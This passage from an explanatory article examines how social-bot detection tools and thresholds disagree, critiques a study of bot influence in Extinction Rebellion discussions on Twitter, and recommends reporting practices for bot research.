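| Political bots | 100% | 38% | 31% |
| Astroturfing accounts | 74% | 58% | 1% |
| Bots in TwiBot-20 | 30% | 16% | 4% |

The tools agree on accounts that openly identify as bots, but on little else. Botometer had an advantage because its developers trained it on these datasets, but that doesn't explain why Tweetbotornot found 99% of one kind of bot and 1% of another. If two researchers used these tools to study the same campaign of purchased accounts, one would report a large botnet and the other almost nothing.

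Researchers usually raise the threshold out of caution. The table also shows that moving Botometer's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 keeps nearly all the self-declared bots but loses more than half of the purchased accounts. In a discussion with 1,000 of each, self-declared bots would go from 55% of the flagged accounts to 74%. A researcher studying deception who raises the threshold will therefore get a sample with a larger share of bots that don't deceive anyone.

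Combining tools doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Alipur and colleagues found that Botometer also detected most of the bots that Tweetbotornot detected, so requiring both tools to agree would give much the same result as using Tweetbotornot alone.

Simple rules also give different results. *Spotting bots, cyborgs and inauthentic activity*, a guide for journalists, contrasts the rule of 50 posts a day that Howard and Kollanyi used with the 72 tweets a day that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab uses. An account that posts 60 times a day is suspicious only under the first rule.

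### What happens to people who answer a bot

Researchers have to decide which accounts are bots before they can measure how bots influence people. Li and colleagues used their bot labels to study tweets about Extinction Rebellion from 18 November to 10 December 2019.

One study counted a user as exposed only if the user had replied to or quoted a bot. Seeing a bot's tweet was not enough, because the researchers thought bots were too common for a single sighting to matter. They compared 303 exposed users with 184 users who had not interacted with a bot in the data but had similar profiles, based on measures such as the number of followers, the number of tweets and how fast these had grown.

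They then used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a program scores the tone of tweets from −1 to 1, and the exposed users average 0.10 before they answer a bot and 0.04 afterwards, while the matched users go from 0.10 to 0.09 over the same period. The exposed users' average fell by 0.06, but 0.01 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is −0.05. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison over the 30 days before and after the first interaction, controlling for factors such as topic and the user's location.

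Users who had answered a bot became more negative than the matched users, whatever the type of bot. The change was largest among people who had been neutral about the protests and was not significant among opponents. People tweeted more after answering an "astroturf" bot, one that Botometer scored as similar to known political bots, and less after answering any other type. Li and colleagues estimate that about two encounters produced one extra tweet.

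The bots do not seem to have changed which side users took. Exposed users' support for the protests was no different afterwards, and 7% of them switched between support and opposition, compared with 6% of the matched users.

The results for activity depend on the definition of a bot. A researcher who counted only disguised political accounts as bots would conclude that bots make people talk more. Counting only the rest would lead to the opposite conclusion, and pooling the two groups might show almost no effect.

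The threshold for labelling an account a bot also affects measured influence. With Botometer's threshold at 0.65, 54% of the tweets that humans retweeted came from bots. At 0.75, the share was 45%. Li and colleagues fairly present these results as similar, but the claim that people retweet bots more than they retweet each other would be true only at the lower threshold. Both shares are also close to the share of accounts they had labelled as bots, so they give little reason to think that bots received more than their proportionate share of attention.

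Li and colleagues also looked at four bursts of intense discussion. In three of them, the number of tweets by bots helped predict the number by humans soon afterwards, even after controlling for retweets of major news outlets. In two, this was significantly stronger than the prediction in the other direction. They conclude that bots drove the volume of heated discussions. But bots and humans may both have been reacting to the same events, with the bots reacting faster. If the detector mistook some very active protesters for bots, the result might also partly reflect enthusiasts tweeting first and others following.

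### How wrong labels change an effect

Mislabelled accounts can make a real effect look smaller. Suppose answering a bot lowers a user's tone by 0.05 and answering a person has no effect. If only 47% of the supposed bots are bots, as in the first example with the detector, the exposed users' average falls by about 0.024. Now suppose 20% of the matched users had answered bots that the detector missed. Their average falls by 0.01, so the estimated effect is the difference, about −0.014, which is less than a third of the real one.

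Li and colleagues could not rule out that some matched users had encountered bots before the study period, and they argue that this would make their estimates conservative.

Labelling errors can inflate a measured effect as well as shrink it, because detectors don't misclassify people at random. Suppose 47% of flagged accounts are bots, and answering one lowers a user's tone by 0.05. Suppose also that the other 53% are mostly people who argue constantly, and answering one of them lowers a user's tone by 0.08. The estimate is then 0.47 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.08, or about 0.066, which is larger than the real effect of bots. If bots had no effect at all, the estimate would still be about 0.042.

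In the Extinction Rebellion study, the matched users resembled the exposed users in their profiles, but they hadn't necessarily answered a stranger about climate protests at the same moment. Someone who replies to a provocative tweet may already be in a bad mood. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' earlier trends, although for tone the result was fairly close to significant (*p* = 0.076). The findings show that people became more negative after answering accounts that two detectors classified as bots, but they are weaker evidence that automation was the cause.

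The same uncertainty affects their conclusion that small effects add up to a "profound" one because bots send so many messages. That conclusion depends on reliable estimates of the number of bots and the effect per encounter. It also assumes that merely seeing a bot's tweet affects people, which the study didn't test, and that effects accumulate, although Li and colleagues say the effects appear to be short-lived.

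### What a study should report

A study that counts bots should define "bot" precisely enough for a reader to classify a scheduled newsroom account, a labelled weather feed and a fake profile run by hand. It should also state whether the accounts used to train its detector fit that definition.

A study should also state its unit, since "30% bots" could refer to accounts, tweets, retweets or links. It should say how many accounts it dropped and why, because leaving out doubtful cases can move a figure from 36% to 48%.

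Yang and colleagues warn that results from different versions of Botometer are usually not comparable. A study should therefore report the version and the dates on which it collected scores, along with the tool and the threshold. Otherwise, an apparent rise in bots between two elections might come from a software update.

Error rates should come from the study's own data, because rates from elsewhere may not apply. Researchers can estimate them by checking random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged accounts. In the example with 170 flagged accounts, a careful check of 100 of them would find about 47 bots. The other 830 accounts include 20 bots that the detector missed, so a check of 100 of those would find two or three. Weighting each group's bot rate by its share of the accounts gives 0.17 × 0.47 + 0.83 × 0.024, or about 10% bots overall.

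The second check is easy to skip because it mostly turns up ordinary people, but the estimate depends on it. If the sample of 100 unflagged accounts happened to include no bots, the estimated total would be 8%, and if it happened to include six, the total would be 13%. Larger samples would narrow that range but wouldn't help with bots that look human to the person checking, so the study should also say what evidence the checkers could see.

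Finally, researchers should report how their results change under other reasonable choices. Li and colleagues repeated their analyses at several values of their threshold. Researchers could do the same for definitions by giving separate figures for openly automated, disguised and partly automated accounts where the data allow. A reader who doesn't count newsroom feeds as bots could then subtract them.

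Researchers who study influence should also repeat the analysis on users who replied, in the same discussion, to accounts that certainly belong to people, such as politicians or named activists. If those users become just as negative as users who replied to suspected bots, the cause is probably the argument, and it makes little difference whether the other account was automated.
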